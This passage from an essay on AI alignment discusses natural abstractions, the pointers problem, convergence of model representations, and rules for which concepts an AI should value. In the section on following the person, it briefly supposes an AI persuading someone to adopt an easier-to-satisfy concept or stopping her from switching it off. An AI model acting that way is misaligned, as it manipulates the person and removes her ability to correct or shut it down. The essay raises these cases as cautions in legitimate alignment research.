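This is more relevant to the pointers problem than nearest-neighbour scores are, because that problem requires a translation. But Koepke and colleagues note that such results come from restricted settings and may not extend to large, varied collections. They also cite work showing that stitched networks can perform well even when their internal representations don't match, so a working adapter doesn't prove that the two networks had the same concepts. Text models also learn from much the same text, so successful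 translation between them doesn't show that the concepts they share are natural.

### Different features from the same network

If networks share concepts, we might hope to list them. One tool meant for this is a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that learns to rebuild another network's internal activity from a large set of features, using only a few at a time. People can often describe what a feature responds to, such as mentions of trees, and some researchers expected the features to reveal the concepts that a network really uses.

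Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, repeatedly trained sparse autoencoders on the same language model and data, changing only the random numbers that training starts from. In one case, each run learned about 131,000 features, and only 30% were shared between runs. They found similar instability in several layers of three language models. An older version of the sparse autoencoder was more stable than the version that was then state of the art.

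This experiment used only one language model, so the differences came from the tool and don't show that language models have different concepts. But they make comparisons between models harder to interpret, because two menus from different models could differ even if the models had identical concepts. Paulo and Belrose recommend treating a menu as a useful way of breaking down a network's activity rather than as a complete and universal list. The thermometer for concepts that Wentworth hopes for would have to give the same reading each time someone used it on the same object, and sparse autoencoders don't yet do that.

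### What AI models share with people

Colour provides one of the clearest comparisons between models and people. Huh and colleagues measured how close together models trained only on text place the names of colours. They also calculated distances between colours from how often the colours occur near one another in a set of small photographs. Both methods roughly reproduced the arrangement that people perceive, in which orange lies between red and yellow. Huh and colleagues also cite earlier work that found larger language models came closer to the human arrangement.

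This result is striking because it shows that a language model, which has no eyes, can recover part of a human concept from human records. But it doesn't show that the human arrangement of colours is natural for observers with other senses. People wrote the text that the model learned from, and they described colours as they saw them. The photographs came from cameras designed to record what human eyes can see. A bee, which sees ultraviolet light, might arrange the same flowers quite differently.

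Several studies compare models with brains. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) derives a test from the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. If greater size and ability push models towards an ideal representation of reality that brains share, then larger and more capable models should resemble brains more closely. Huh and colleagues cite substantial similarities between vision models and the visual system, and suggest that brains and models face the same problem of finding structure in images and sounds. They also cite a study in which the training data strongly affected how well models matched brains.

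*Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (2025) reports that vision and language models converge on a shared meaning for pictures and text, and that this meaning reflects subtle distinctions that people also make. This is more optimistic than Koepke and colleagues' finding that vision and language models agree mostly on broad categories.

But even perfect agreement between representations would not show what they represent. Suppose a variable in a network becomes active whenever the camera shows a tree, and also when it shows a convincing plastic one. The variable may stand for trees, with an occasional mistake, or for anything that is a tree or looks like one. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that statistical comparisons of the kind used to support the Platonic Representation Hypothesis can't show which interpretation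 is right. Two networks might match perfectly because both track what looks like a tree.

The paper recommends testing how a network uses its representations in a task. For the landowner's AI, we might check whether the variable changes when the AI learns that her neighbour has wired plastic leaves to the oak. A variable for living trees should change, even though the camera image stays the same.

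### Did they all learn from us?

The simplest explanation for most of this agreement is that the models learned from human records. People decide what to photograph, how to frame it and how to caption it. Cameras and microphones record roughly what human eyes and ears can detect. Large collections of text and pictures are therefore different samples of the same human culture. A vision model and a language model may share a concept of a car because people photograph and describe cars in related ways.

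On this account, models converge because they learn about the world at a human scale, from records that people chose to make, using networks with similar biases toward simple solutions. A model trained only on the movements of galaxies or the folding of proteins might form concepts with no human counterpart. Even all the available datasets combined would still reflect human choices, because people designed the telescopes and chose which proteins to study. Huh and colleagues acknowledge a related source of bias, that developers often try to make AI systems resemble people. They also accept that systems built for one narrow task may not converge.

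The experiments so far fit this account well, but they would also fit if natural abstractions were common. On either account, better models should agree more about broad categories because they extract more of the structure in their data, and vision and language models could still differ over details. Koepke and colleagues say the broad agreement is what we should expect from overlapping internet data.

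The claim that models agree *only* because of human data is harder to defend. Some of the vision models in these studies learned from pictures that people had chosen, but without any captions or labels. The models could still group cars together, because wheels, windows and headlights occur together in the world. Human choices affect which patterns appear often enough for a model to learn, but they don't create all of those patterns. A model trained on human records could therefore learn some concepts that are both natural and human, and others that are only human, like the novel-reading alien's concept of a gentleman.

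To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to change the human filter and keep the world the same. For example, they could train one model on people's holiday photographs of a forest and another on laser scans and sound recordings made there at random places and times. If both models learned to distinguish oaks from pines, it would be hard to attribute the shared concept to the photographers. The comparison would still be imperfect because people built both kinds of instrument.

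For an AI that serves people today, it may not matter much which explanation is correct. Even if it has a concept like the landowner's because it has read a great deal of human writing, people can still refer to that concept. But the explanation will matter if AI systems come to learn mostly from their own experience. Such systems should still form the shared concepts if those concepts are natural, but may not if they came from human data.

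AlphaZero, a chess program from Google DeepMind, is an early example of such a system. It learned by playing against itself, without studying any human games. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut and colleagues searched its internal representations for concepts that human players might lack. They kept only those that another network could learn from examples and that seemed to be absent from human games. Four leading grandmasters then tried to solve chess positions that illustrated the concepts and studied the moves that AlphaZero preferred. All four did better when they tried new positions afterwards.

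With only four players, it is hard to rule out that practice explains some of the improvement. If the grandmasters did learn the concepts, then AlphaZero had ideas that strong human players had not formed, even though people have studied the game for centuries. In that case, people and machines studying the same game don't always form the same concepts, at least not at the same time. But people could learn the concepts they lacked, as Wentworth predicted they would with an AI's molecular squiggles.

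Chess is a favourable case, though. The grandmasters and AlphaZero already had the pieces, the legal moves and the aim of the game in common, and the researchers had discarded any concept that another network could not learn. The grandmasters had also trained for years in the simpler ideas that the new ones build on, and an amateur shown the same positions might have learned very little.

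## How the two senses are confused in talk of human values

Most of the experiments on shared concepts used things like cars, trees and colours, but alignment researchers most want to know about human values. In discussions of values, the word "concept" often changes its sense halfway through an argument. Someone starts from a fact about minds, such as how many people have a concept, and ends with a claim about the world, or goes the other way. These arguments need an unstated premise that is usually false or at least unproven.

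### Few people track it, so it is not natural

One such argument has a single stated premise:

1. Most people have no concept that tracks this pattern.
2. Therefore, the pattern is not a natural abstraction.

The confusion came up in the discussion under Wentworth's exchange with Martín Soto. One participant argued that a certain psychological trait was not a natural abstraction, because the people who have it mostly keep it private and others never see enough of it to form an accurate idea. Another answered with the example of the whitebark pine, which grows both upright and as a shrub. He imagined that many people dislike the shrubs and use the pine's Latin name as an insult.

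Suppose a mountainside has 30 shrubby firs and 200 whitebark pines, 50 of which are also shrubby. Hikers who call every shrubby conifer a whitebark pine apply the name to 80 plants. They wrongly include the 30 firs and miss the 150 upright pines. All 200 pines still belong to one species, whatever the hikers call them.

The missing premise is that a pattern is natural only if most people track it, which the definition of a natural abstraction rules out.

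The first participant replied that few people observe the trait closely, so everyone would do better to use categories that other people can apply. This is advice about individual concepts. It may be good advice for conversation, since a forester who tells hikers to spare the whitebark pines should know which plants they will think she means. He also argued that people who use the word for the trait lump several different conditions together. If he is right, the word doesn't pick out the trait, but the trait could still be a natural abstraction.

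If people have had a good chance to notice a pattern and haven't, their ignorance can be evidence that the pattern isn't natural. *Natural Abstractions*, by Chan, Lang and Jenner, gives the example of snow. Someone who has never seen snow has no concept of it, but will learn it from very few examples after moving somewhere cold. The paper includes this ability in the natural abstraction hypothesis, as the claim that general-purpose minds can in principle learn all natural abstractions. So if botanists had studied the pines for decades with good instruments and still found no use for the species, that would be some evidence that the species was not natural. A survey of hikers would be very weak evidence, because most hikers haven't studied the pines.

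### Many minds share it, so the world singles it out

The opposite mistake starts from agreement:

1. Many different minds have the same concept.
2. Therefore, the concept refers to a natural abstraction.

This argument assumes that only the structure of the world could have made those minds agree. But they may agree because they learned from the same teachers, like the alien who got the concept of a gentleman from English novels, or because they are built alike.

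Chan, Lang and Jenner warn that researchers sometimes conflate two hypotheses. The first, which they call the universality hypothesis, is that most cognitive systems, including people and neural networks, learn some of the same abstractions. The second, the redundant information hypothesis, is that these shared abstractions are functions of information that many parts of a system carry. The first could be true and the second false, for instance if minds shared abstractions mainly because they had similar designs.

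The word "natural" makes the two senses easy to confuse. *Natural Abstractions* uses it for the abstractions that most cognitive systems use. On that definition, the argument from agreement is trivially correct, since "natural" already means "shared". If "natural" means "singled out by the structure of the world", agreement is only evidence that an abstraction is natural, and that evidence is stronger when the minds differ more. The similarities between powerful AI models that Quanta Magazine (2026) describes may therefore be weak evidence, since similar training could explain them.

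Agreement among people is even weaker evidence. Wentworth has argued that people can work out what a word means from a few examples only because there are few natural candidates for its meaning. A commenter on one of his posts accepted this for trees but not for human values. He said that people pick up the phrase "human values" quickly, but that, being human, they already share a huge amount of mental structure. Chan, Lang and Jenner likewise say that similarities between human minds are only weak evidence about minds in general, and that psychology may be more useful for showing that some abstractions are not universal.

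*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* (2026) proposes that minds come to share abstractions when they face similar pressures and learn in similar environments, much as animals evolve similar bodies. Sharks and dolphins had very different ancestors but have similar bodies because both needed to swim fast in water. Their shape also depends on having a spine. Squid hunt in the same water without one and look nothing like sharks. Under this hypothesis, aliens subject to our physics should discover arithmetic and geometry. If they also live at about our scale, they should have categories like liquids and containers, and if they study the Earth, they should learn about chairs, money and promises.

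The post illustrates the difference with an experiment by Fort and colleagues on image classifiers, networks that name what is in a picture. An ordinary classifier agrees with people about photographs of apples, but someone can make it confidently report a toaster by changing the pixels so slightly that a person barely notices. Fort and colleagues instead trained classifiers to give the same answer for copies of each image at several resolutions. To fool these classifiers, an attacker had to make changes that people could recognise. For example, an attack turned a cloud into a mountain by adding a dark outline and using the white parts as snow, and an elephant into a dinosaur by making it green and adding spikes.

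So agreement about ordinary photographs did not show that the first classifiers had the human concept of an apple. According to the post, human-like visual concepts depend on the network's design as well as on the pictures. A defender of natural abstractions could answer that the better design found a pattern that the worse one had missed, as we would expect if the pattern is in the world. The experiment doesn't show which explanation is right, because people chose the pictures and labels and were also the standard of success.

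The post's example for values is Claude Opus 3, a language model from Anthropic whose behaviour has led some people to believe that training can find a general and possibly natural abstraction of goodness. The post says that the model's concept of goodness and ours may instead agree in most ordinary cases but differ when an AI optimises hard for one of them, as happened with the apples. The post's author doesn't know which is true.

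One reply to the post questioned whether the two hypotheses are different. It argued that if the only pressures minds need to share are to predict well and to save time and memory, then nearly every mind shares them, and whatever concepts those minds converge on are fully natural. The same commenter guessed that minds in general would not converge on "good" as people know it, but that it might be a natural abstraction for someone trying to predict people. Another commenter thought that intelligent social primates would converge on something like "good", but that intelligent creatures with the social structure of ants might not.

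### The things people value are natural, so human values are too

The third confusion has attracted the most discussion:

1. The things that people value, such as trees, cars and other people, are natural abstractions.
2. Therefore, human values are a natural abstraction.

*The Pointers Problem* writes a person's utility as u(X), where X stands for the variables she cares about and u is the rule that turns their values into a number. The premise is about X but the conclusion is about u, so the conclusion follows only if natural inputs always come with a natural way of weighing them.

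If three inputs can each be true or false (the oak is alive, the road is open, the neighbour is happy), there are 2³ = 8 combinations and 8! = 40,320 ways to rank them without ties. The landowner and the road crew could agree perfectly about what each input means and still rank the combinations in opposite orders.

Wentworth's *Alignment By Default* (2020) is the best-known source of the confusion. He asked whether just continuing with existing methods might produce an AI that pursues human values, and put the probability at about 10%.

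Wentworth began with an imaginary model that simulates every molecule in some people. The model contains all the information about their values, but we could not find the values in it without knowing which patterns of molecules to look for. The same is true of trees in a simulated forest. Yet researchers have found real networks, trained only to predict, in which "tree" corresponds to something as simple as one neuron, or one direction in the combined activity of a few. His explanation was that "tree" is a natural abstraction, and therefore useful to a network with limited capacity.

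He then extended this to people. The concept "human" summarises what one person can tell us about distant people, so it should be natural in the same way. He expected human values to be part of the information in that concept, roughly as branching patterns are part of the information in the concept "tree". On this basis he gave a 70% chance that a broad class of systems trained for prediction would end up with a simple internal representation of human values. Getting an AI to pursue those values is a separate step, and he gave a 10–20% chance that training on data about what people want would achieve it if the representation existed. Multiplying the two gives 7–14%, in line with his overall figure.

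The weak step is from "human" to "human values". A commenter argued that minds form some abstractions to predict and others to choose actions that bring rewards. "Tree" belongs to the first group, and there is good reason to expect other predictors to find it. Human values belong to the second group and may be a jumble of habits for particular situations, which makes sense only to a creature with the same rewards. He added that the comparison with branching made him more worried, because a tree's branches are a mess.

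Wentworth replied that the position of each branch is random, but the distribution of branch lengths and angles is stable within a species and is one of the main things that make it recognisable. That distribution is the natural abstraction. This is a good answer about trees. For values, it suggests that the natural abstraction would describe how people's values are distributed. An AI could learn from it what share of landowners count hazel as a tree, for example, but not whether a particular landowner does.

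In the same discussion, he said the commenter had confused two claims. One is that human values are a natural abstraction of something. The other, which he was defending, is that people's *notion* of human values is a natural abstraction of their actual values, the pile of heuristics produced by evolution.

Later he described his position more narrowly. He was confident only that the inputs to human values are natural abstractions, because people care about things like trees and cars, not quantum fields. He said the 70% had been for this claim and the natural abstraction hypothesis together, and that he had since raised it to at least 85%. He was agnostic about whether human values are themselves a natural abstraction, mainly because they vary between cultures much more than the concept of a tree does. He said that practically everyone he had talked to about the post had missed this distinction,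 and that the post "unfortunately did a poor job communicating" it.

Readers can hardly be blamed for confusing the two senses, since *Alignment By Default* itself asks whether human values are a natural abstraction, argues against the usual reasons for saying no, and attaches the 70% to "a simple embedding of human values". A reviewer who thought highly of the post summarised its argument that way and had to add a correction. The claim about people's notion of their values also covers much more than the inputs. Wentworth himself seems to have seen the distinction clearly only after writing the post.

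The narrower claim is still useful because it answers part of the pointers problem: it explains how people can value things in the world while describing them in terms from their own heads. It also implies that values are easier to learn, since ranking eight combinations of known inputs takes far less data than ranking images. Even a ten-by-ten picture of black or white dots has 2¹⁰⁰ possible versions, or about 10³⁰. The reviewer similarly pointed out that an AI that already has the right features needs fewer examples of what people want. But it will still need some, and it will need to know how those examples relate to what people value.

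### A sphere or a human shape

Wentworth said he was agnostic, and a reply distinguished two readings of "human values are a natural abstraction". The first is that human values are a simple pattern that many alien civilisations would think of without ever meeting us. The second is that anybody who deals with humans will end up representing them, under a heading like "whatever humans mean by 'human values'".

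The reply compares these to two shapes. Most civilisations would have a concept of a sphere. Few would think of the exact shape of a human body, but any alien that visited the Earth would soon need a mental shorthand for it. The reply's writer thought human values were not like the sphere, and were probably like the human shape in the ways that matter.

The two readings support different plans. If values were like the sphere, an AI might adopt goals close to them even if its training was imprecise. Some researchers hope to learn how people become altruistic and to design an AI's training so that it becomes altruistic too. According to the reply, this plan faces a problem if the sphere reading is false. The human-shape reading would be enough for retargeting the search, a plan in which researchers find the AI's representation of human values and make it the target of the AI's planning. This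 plan doesn't require the AI to be inclined to care about those values on its own.

*Natural Abstractions* describes an "especially fortunate world" in which most AI systems learn human values as natural abstractions, so that even crude alignment methods might work. This sounds plausible on the sphere reading but is much less obvious on the human-shape reading, because visitors can know exactly what shape we are without wishing to look like us. The review also says that the universality hypothesis would help even if values were not natural, because AI systems would still have simple representations of many other human concepts, and researchers would have a better chance of understanding the systems' internal workings.

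According to the reply, even the human shape is likely to cause trouble. People have no utility function written in their brains, so there may be several valid answers to what a given person values. Each person's preferences are also unique in detail, and there are different ways to combine them. The author hoped for one answer that people would recognise as correct, or at least a short list.

We can make this more exact by specifying the parts of the system, as the definition of a natural latent requires. If the parts are different people, what we could learn from any one of them about all the rest might include a dislike of pain and an attachment to one's children. It would not include the landowner's view of hazel, because nobody could work that out from her neighbours. If the parts are different months of her life, her view of hazel could be close to a natural latent, because it shows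 in what she cuts down and what she leaves standing in almost any month. "Human values" might therefore mean what people have in common or what one person wants, and either could be natural relative to its own set of parts.

### Concepts whose boundaries depend on the thinker

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of AI alignment research, gave a reason to think that values are a harder case than trees when he replied to Wentworth's *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024). In that post, Wentworth looked for a single belief that could explain most of their disagreements. He guessed that Yudkowsky rejects the natural abstraction hypothesis, because Yudkowsky had written in 2022 that an AI would be "utterly alien on a staggering scale".

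Yudkowsky's reply was more moderate. He expected an AI's ontology to match ours noticeably in the parts used only to predict nature, and would not be surprised to find distinct thoughts about electrons there. He expected a worse match for concepts about actions, and the worst for concepts he called reflective, whose boundaries depend on the thinker's own internals as well as on facts about the environment.

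His example is "easy to understand". What a person finds easy depends on the effort it takes, and an AI may have nothing that corresponds to effort. It might instead sort problems by how well seven kinds of method work on them. He allowed that this concept might still be general enough for an AI to have a matching one. But he classed human values as heavily reflective, along with corrigibility, an AI's willingness to accept correction from people. He added that most people cannot tell when a concept is reflective, because they mistake its boundary for a feature of the environment.

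Asked for more examples, one participant offered "easy to understand" and "appealing" as reflective concepts and "apple", "gluon" and "marriage" as ordinary ones. Someone objected that whether two people were married depends on what the speaker gives weight to. After an annulment and a civil divorce, a Catholic priest might say that they were never married, while their friends say that they were. As evidence that values are reflective, a participant pointed out that much of what people want concerns their own feelings or control over their own futures. By contrast, a robot that only wants less blue in the universe is concerned with itself only to the extent that it is blue.

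It is tempting to turn this into an argument that an AI will not have the concept of human values at all:

1. The boundaries of human values depend on the internals of human minds.
2. An AI has different internals.
3. Therefore, an AI will not form the concept of human values.

This would follow only if an AI had to consult its own internals to learn where the boundaries are. But human minds are part of the AI's environment. A commenter made this point by saying that we could in principle learn to predict an intelligent alien species' values, and what it finds easy to understand, without asking how we would feel in its place. The meaning of "easy to understand" depends on the speaker, as with "nearby", but "easy for a human to understand" means the same thing whoever says it and describes a pattern in the world.

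Wentworth gave a similar answer about a year and a half later. He said there is an argument that "easy for a human to understand" is a natural concept for anyone who has to predict humans, though he was not confident of it. He thought it obvious that an AI would not apply the concept to itself the way people do. He concluded that we can't rely on our intuitions about how an AI will use such concepts and shouldn't expect it to care about them, but that these concepts might still be useful for alignment. He guessed that Yudkowsky would mostly agree.

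Yudkowsky's argument still holds as a warning about AIs that judge by their own standards. If the mayor asks her AI for a plan that is easy to understand, and the AI judges by what is easy for itself, it may give her one that no human can follow. The AI needs the concept "easy for humans to understand", and it has to know that this is what she means.

Wentworth also doubted that corrigibility is reflective. Yudkowsky had approached it by imagining an error-prone AI building a second AI, and asking how the first would want the second to behave. This way of finding the concept is very reflective, but the behaviour it leads to might not be, and someone might be able to describe that behaviour directly. Similarly, a speaker can refer to the number seven as "the number I am thinking of", a description that depends on the speaker's mind even though the number itself doesn't.

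*My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* describes an extreme case of what could follow if Yudkowsky is right that the natural abstraction hypothesis fails. A faithful translation of human concepts would not fit inside the AI, so the AI could not represent what our words mean. Developers could then neither give it human values nor rely on it to follow instructions. Wentworth would find a 99% probability of catastrophe reasonable in that world. However, he called this story oversimplified and thought that, if the hypothesis failed, a translation would more likely exist but be very long, so developers would need great precision to instil it. He put a 10–20% probability on Yudkowsky being basically right about the hypothesis.

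Another participant argued that an AI which predicts people well should represent their values fairly explicitly, because treating people as pursuing goals is an efficient way to predict them. Somebody objected that what people pursue is often very different from the values they profess. The first participant replied that both would be useful to the AI, because people's professed values affect what they do even when they don't live up to them. Knowing what people would value if they thought harder might also help the AI predict them, just as a teacher who knows the right answer to a maths problem can better predict students' mistakes.

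If this is correct, the AI has at least three variables that someone could call "human values": what people pursue, what they say they value, and what they would value on reflection. All three could be useful for prediction and still differ from one another. The objector suspected that none of them would give coherent guidance, even for one person, in circumstances very unlike any that people have lived in so far. So an AI's need to predict people doesn't imply that it has a single concept of their values, or that its concept would be fit to act on.

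### Concepts that people make natural

A concept that depends on people can still refer to a natural abstraction. *Natural Abstractions* counts cars as natural, probably in the same way as trees, even though cars exist only because people build them. Philosophers dispute whether artefacts can be natural kinds, but anyone who studies the Earth today will find millions of similar cars and can learn about some of them by examining others.

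Kosher food is a harder case. A commenter on Wentworth's exchange with Soto asked whether anyone but a religious Jew would naturally develop the concept of a kosher animal. Jewish dietary law allows land animals that chew the cud and have split hooves, which include cattle and sheep but not pigs. A zoologist who took no interest in people might well notice that cattle and sheep belong together. She would have no reason to notice that beef stops being kosher if the butcher kills the animal incorrectly or the cook serves it with milk.

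Her colleague who studies people, however, can learn the main rules from the shops, menus and kitchens of one observant community, or from those of another far away. Once we know the rules, the details of a kitchen in one community tell us little about a kitchen in the other. So the main rules come close to a natural latent over communities, though finer points on which communities disagree would not. The commenter similarly expected an AI to learn the concept if predicting people was important enough to it. "Kosher" is natural for someone studying people, but probably not for someone studying only animals. This doesn't settle what an AI should do when somebody asks it for a kosher meal.

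Wentworth thought, without being very confident, that niceness and cooperation were more likely than human values to be natural abstractions. He also accepted a point from the alignment researcher Nate Soares, that the human versions may be specific to an environment made up mostly of human minds. Another commenter said much the same about justice. Game theory may supply some natural concepts here, since any creatures that deal with each other repeatedly have a use for the idea of returning a favour. But human ideas of justice also depend on complicated social instincts that are products of our particular evolutionary history, so it would be surprising if aliens had arrived at the same ones.

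Someone can also have a concept without having the matching instinct. A reply to *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* noted that people are neither completely selfish nor completely altruistic, yet have clear concepts of both extremes. An alien might likewise have a precise concept of human niceness without being nice.

The same commenter who discussed justice suggested that an unnatural concept can become natural if influential enough agents use it, because their actions make it important for predicting distant things. Wentworth agreed. For example, when the US Supreme Court classed the tomato as a vegetable for tax purposes, the category began to affect what importers paid at every port, even though botany had not changed, so an alien economist would need the category to make sense of the payment records.

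Concepts can also stop being natural. Wentworth gave the example of a single tree that survives the destruction of the Earth. Its genetic sequence would be the same as before, but much of it would no longer be a natural abstraction because, with no other trees left, it would not carry information about anything far away.

This matters for AI because a powerful AI would be an influential agent. Suppose the landowner's AI came to manage every wood in the country and applied her private idea of a tree, protecting the palms and clearing the hazel. After fifty years, any observer could work out her distinction from almost any wood. Other AI systems trained on data from those woods would learn it too, and researchers comparing the systems would find that they agreed. The systems would be agreeing on a real pattern in the woods, but one AI would have created that pattern by following one person's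 concept.

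## Which concepts an AI should value, tested on hard cases

To protect the landowner's trees, her AI needs a rule for what counts as a tree when her idea of one doesn't match the patterns in the world. There are at least four candidate rules, although few writers defend any one of them for every concept.

- *Follow the world*: the AI values the natural abstraction closest to the person's concept.
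- *Follow the person*: the AI values the person's own concept, applied as she would apply it.
- *Follow a trusted model*: the AI values whatever its own better model says, provided that she believes, by her own lights, that this model tracks what she cares about.
- *Follow the revised concept*: the AI values the concept as she would revise it on learning more.

On any sensible reading, the dead oak with plastic leaves counts as dead under all four. The four differ on the hazel, the aspens and much of what people care about more than trees.

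### Putnam's argument for following the world

The best argument for following the world comes from the philosophy of language. In *Meaning and Reference* (1973), the philosopher Hilary Putnam imagined a planet called Twin Earth, where people speak English and call the liquid in their lakes "water". The liquid is a compound other than H₂O, which he calls XYZ, and at normal temperatures nobody could tell the two apart without some chemistry. In 1750 nobody on either planet knew that chemistry, so a man on Earth and his exact double on Twin Earth could have had all the same thoughts and feelings about what they called "water". Yet one was talking about H₂O and the other about XYZ.

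Putnam explains the difference with the example of someone who points to a glass and says "this is water". She assumes that the glass holds the liquid that she and other speakers usually call "water", and she means that anything else is water only if it is the same liquid. Finding out whether two liquids are the same may take any amount of research. If an Englishman in 1750 had called a flask of XYZ "water", he would have been wrong, although chemists could not have corrected him until about fifty years later. An AI that relied only on his beliefs could have filled his pond with XYZ and concluded that it had completed the task.

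In Putnam's other main example, he admits that he can't tell an elm from a beech, and that his ideas of the two trees are exactly the same. But when he says "elm" he still refers to elms, because he relies on speakers who can tell the difference. Suppose the landowner can't tell them apart either, and she asks her AI to treat the elms in her wood for Dutch elm disease, which does not attack beeches. The AI can't tell which trees to treat if it consults only her idea of an elm. If it goes by what "elm" actually refers to, it will treat the elms, which is surely what she wants.

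Externalism, the view that meaning depends partly on a speaker's surroundings, is now close to standard. In the New Statesman (2025), the philosopher Sarah Sawyer says, "We're all externalists now."

Wentworth holds a similar view about goals. In *The Pointers Problem* he wrote that an alien could recognise the pattern behind our word "tree", because the pattern's predictive power doesn't come from anyone's model. In January 2025 he argued more generally that most goals make sense only if certain patterns hold in the world. One of his examples is a farmer who wants his newest hen to be third in the pecking order. This goal depends on hens forming a ranking, whether or not the farmer has ever thought about it. Ten hens make 45 pairs, and in each pair either hen could peck the other, so there are 2⁴⁵ possible arrangements, or about 35 trillion. Only 10! of them, about 3.6 million, are pecking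 orders, in which every hen pecks exactly those ranked below her. If hens pecked at random, only about one flock in ten million would have a pecking order, and usually there would be no third place for the new hen to take.

Externalism doesn't always tell the AI which pattern to follow. If the landowner points at an aspen trunk and says "this is a tree", another thing might count as the same because it is a trunk, shares the same roots or belongs to the same species. Putnam always insisted that what counts as a natural kind depends on people's interests, and he came to reject the idea that water is necessarily H₂O. *Externalism without Essentialism* argues that this position is unstable, because externalism can't support his verdict about Twin Earth unless kinds have essences. In *The meaning of 'meaning'*, Putnam (1975) uses "tree" as his example of a word with many borderline cases. So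 an externalist may be unable to say whether hazel, which grows as a clump of stems and is often called a shrub, is a tree.

People also don't always care about exactly what their words refer to. As Putnam points out, most people want a wedding ring to be gold, not just look like gold. But if the landowner asks for water for her saplings, and they grow equally well on XYZ, she may not mind which liquid they get. In *Comment on Fodor's 'Cognitive Science and the Twin Earth Problem'*, Putnam says he would translate a Twin Earth speaker's "water" as "water", and whether he added a footnote about XYZ would depend on why he was translating. Similarly, an AI that follows the world needs to know the purpose of a request to tell whether such a difference matters.

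### Following the person

The best argument for following the person is that the landowner made the request, so her idea of a tree should decide what it covers. The hazel is hers to cut. If a botanist told her that hazel is really a tree, she might well not care, and an AI that then stopped her from cutting it would be serving the botanist. The US Supreme Court reasoned in a similar way about the tomato.

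Safety is another reason not to let an AI replace her concept with one it considers better. The AI may choose a concept that is easier to satisfy, or persuade her to adopt one. Demski has discussed a rule meant to prevent this, under which the AI always helps the person as she is at that moment. It then has no reason to change what she will want tomorrow, unless she already wants to change. The AI's goals will be inconsistent over time, but only as inconsistent as hers, and Demski suggests that this may be the best anyone can do for someone who disagrees with her future self. A commenter pointed out that the same inconsistency could do much more damage in an agent far more capable than a person. The alternative is for the AI to keep serving the values she had when she switched it on, but then it might stop her from later changing her mind or switching it off.

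To apply a concept "as she would apply it", the AI has to give her the relevant facts first, in terms she already uses, and then apply her concept to those facts. If it asked only what she would say on seeing the oak, a dead oak with plastic leaves would be good enough. Giving her the facts works for any fact that her world-model has a variable for. For example, she knows what it would mean for the oak to be dead, so the AI can tell her that it is.

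She can't use facts in this way if her model can't represent them. De Blanc distinguishes uncertainty about the state of the world within one model from uncertainty about which model is correct. An AI that follows the person can resolve the first kind for her but has no instructions for the second. De Blanc suggests that designers might remove the distinction by writing one large model, assigning utilities to only some of its states, and having the agent extend them to the rest, but the agent would still need to know how to do so.

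### Trusting a better model

In 2021 Demski suggested that people could have reasons to believe an AI's model of something like depression even when it is too detailed for them to check part by part. He compared the AI to a practising psychiatrist who also has a philosophy degree, a doctorate in psychology, and a Nobel prize for a theory of depression that has led to better treatments. You might trust her judgement of how depressed someone is much more than your own, even if you couldn't follow her theory.

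His condition is that, according to the person's own beliefs, the AI's estimates of what she cares about are robustly correlated with the truth. Suppose a mother can't tell whether her son is depressed and starts from even odds. She believes that her own judgement of such things is right 80% of the time, that the AI's is right 95% of the time, and that their mistakes are unrelated. She then judges that he is well, but the AI reports that he is depressed. By her own beliefs, the odds that he is depressed are

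(0.95 / 0.05) × (0.2 / 0.8) = 4.75 to 1,

or about 83%. She doesn't have to adopt the AI's model to conclude that she is probably mistaken.

The condition requires a correlation with the truth, not with her opinion. The two judges in this example agree only 0.95 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 77% of the time. If designers rewarded agreement, they would get an AI that copied her judgement, which would agree with her every time but be right only 80% of the time, rather than 95%.

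Plain translation between the two models has no such condition, so it can leave the AI acting on a bad match. De Blanc's method, for example, returns the pair of maps with the smallest mismatch, however large that mismatch is. Under Demski's condition, if the person doesn't believe that any variable in the AI's model tracks what she cares about, the AI isn't permitted to pursue any of them. He wanted this kind of graceful failure to follow from the target itself, without a separate safeguard.

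He also doubted that people who want help have much reason to care about faithful translation. The mother wants her son to recover. She doesn't need each of her ideas about depression to have a counterpart in the AI's model, and would be glad to learn that some of them were wrong.

However, the condition is only as reliable as the beliefs it depends on. Someone may trust a model because it is accurate or because its maker is persuasive. Demski assumes that people can examine how the AI was designed, including whether it is trying to fool them, even if they can't understand everything it has learned. The amount of protection depends on how well they can do this.

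### Concepts that change as people learn

A trusted model can improve the mother's estimates without changing her concept of depression. But people also revise their concepts when they learn that the world is different from what they thought. De Blanc ended his paper by observing that people go through ontological crises too, and proposing that researchers find out how people reinterpret their values when they do.

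Stuart Armstrong, formerly of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, discusses a similar question in AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*. He describes *model splintering*, in which the features someone used to define a goal stop working in a new situation, and *concept extrapolation*, which extends the goal to that situation. He puts all such changes on one scale, from a car in a new colour, which is obviously still a car, to a revolution in physics.

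Some old concepts have only one successor. Energy means something slightly different after Einstein's theory of relativity, but physicists had no real choice about what to carry over. People also used to have a single idea of heat and cold, based on how the day felt, and it has at least two successors. One is temperature as a physical quantity, which physicists define as the rate at which a system's energy changes with its entropy. The other is the feeling. A steel bench and a wooden bench left outside all night have the same temperature, but the steel one feels colder. An AI that stores vaccines should use the physical quantity, and one that keeps someone's grandmother comfortable should pay more attention to the feeling.

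An AI may not discover that a concept can be extended in two ways until it meets a case where the two differ. Armstrong's example is a set of pictures, each with one handwritten digit above another. The training pictures show either two zeros, labelled "zero", or two ones, labelled "one". The label might refer to the top digit, the bottom digit or any of hundreds of smaller strokes, and nothing in the training pictures shows which. When the AI sees unlabelled pictures with a zero above a one, it can tell that the top and bottom digits are separate features and that it needs to ask which one matters. The aspen grove reveals a similar ambiguity in "tree", because its many trunks share one root system. In an oak wood every trunk has its own roots, so the landowner never had to decide whether she was counting trunks or root systems.

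Revising concepts has worked well in ethics. Armstrong's favourite example is the American declaration that "all men are created equal", which he thinks leads fairly directly to votes for women, though the men who signed it did not intend this. An AI that had followed the signers' own concept in 1776 would have kept their exclusions.

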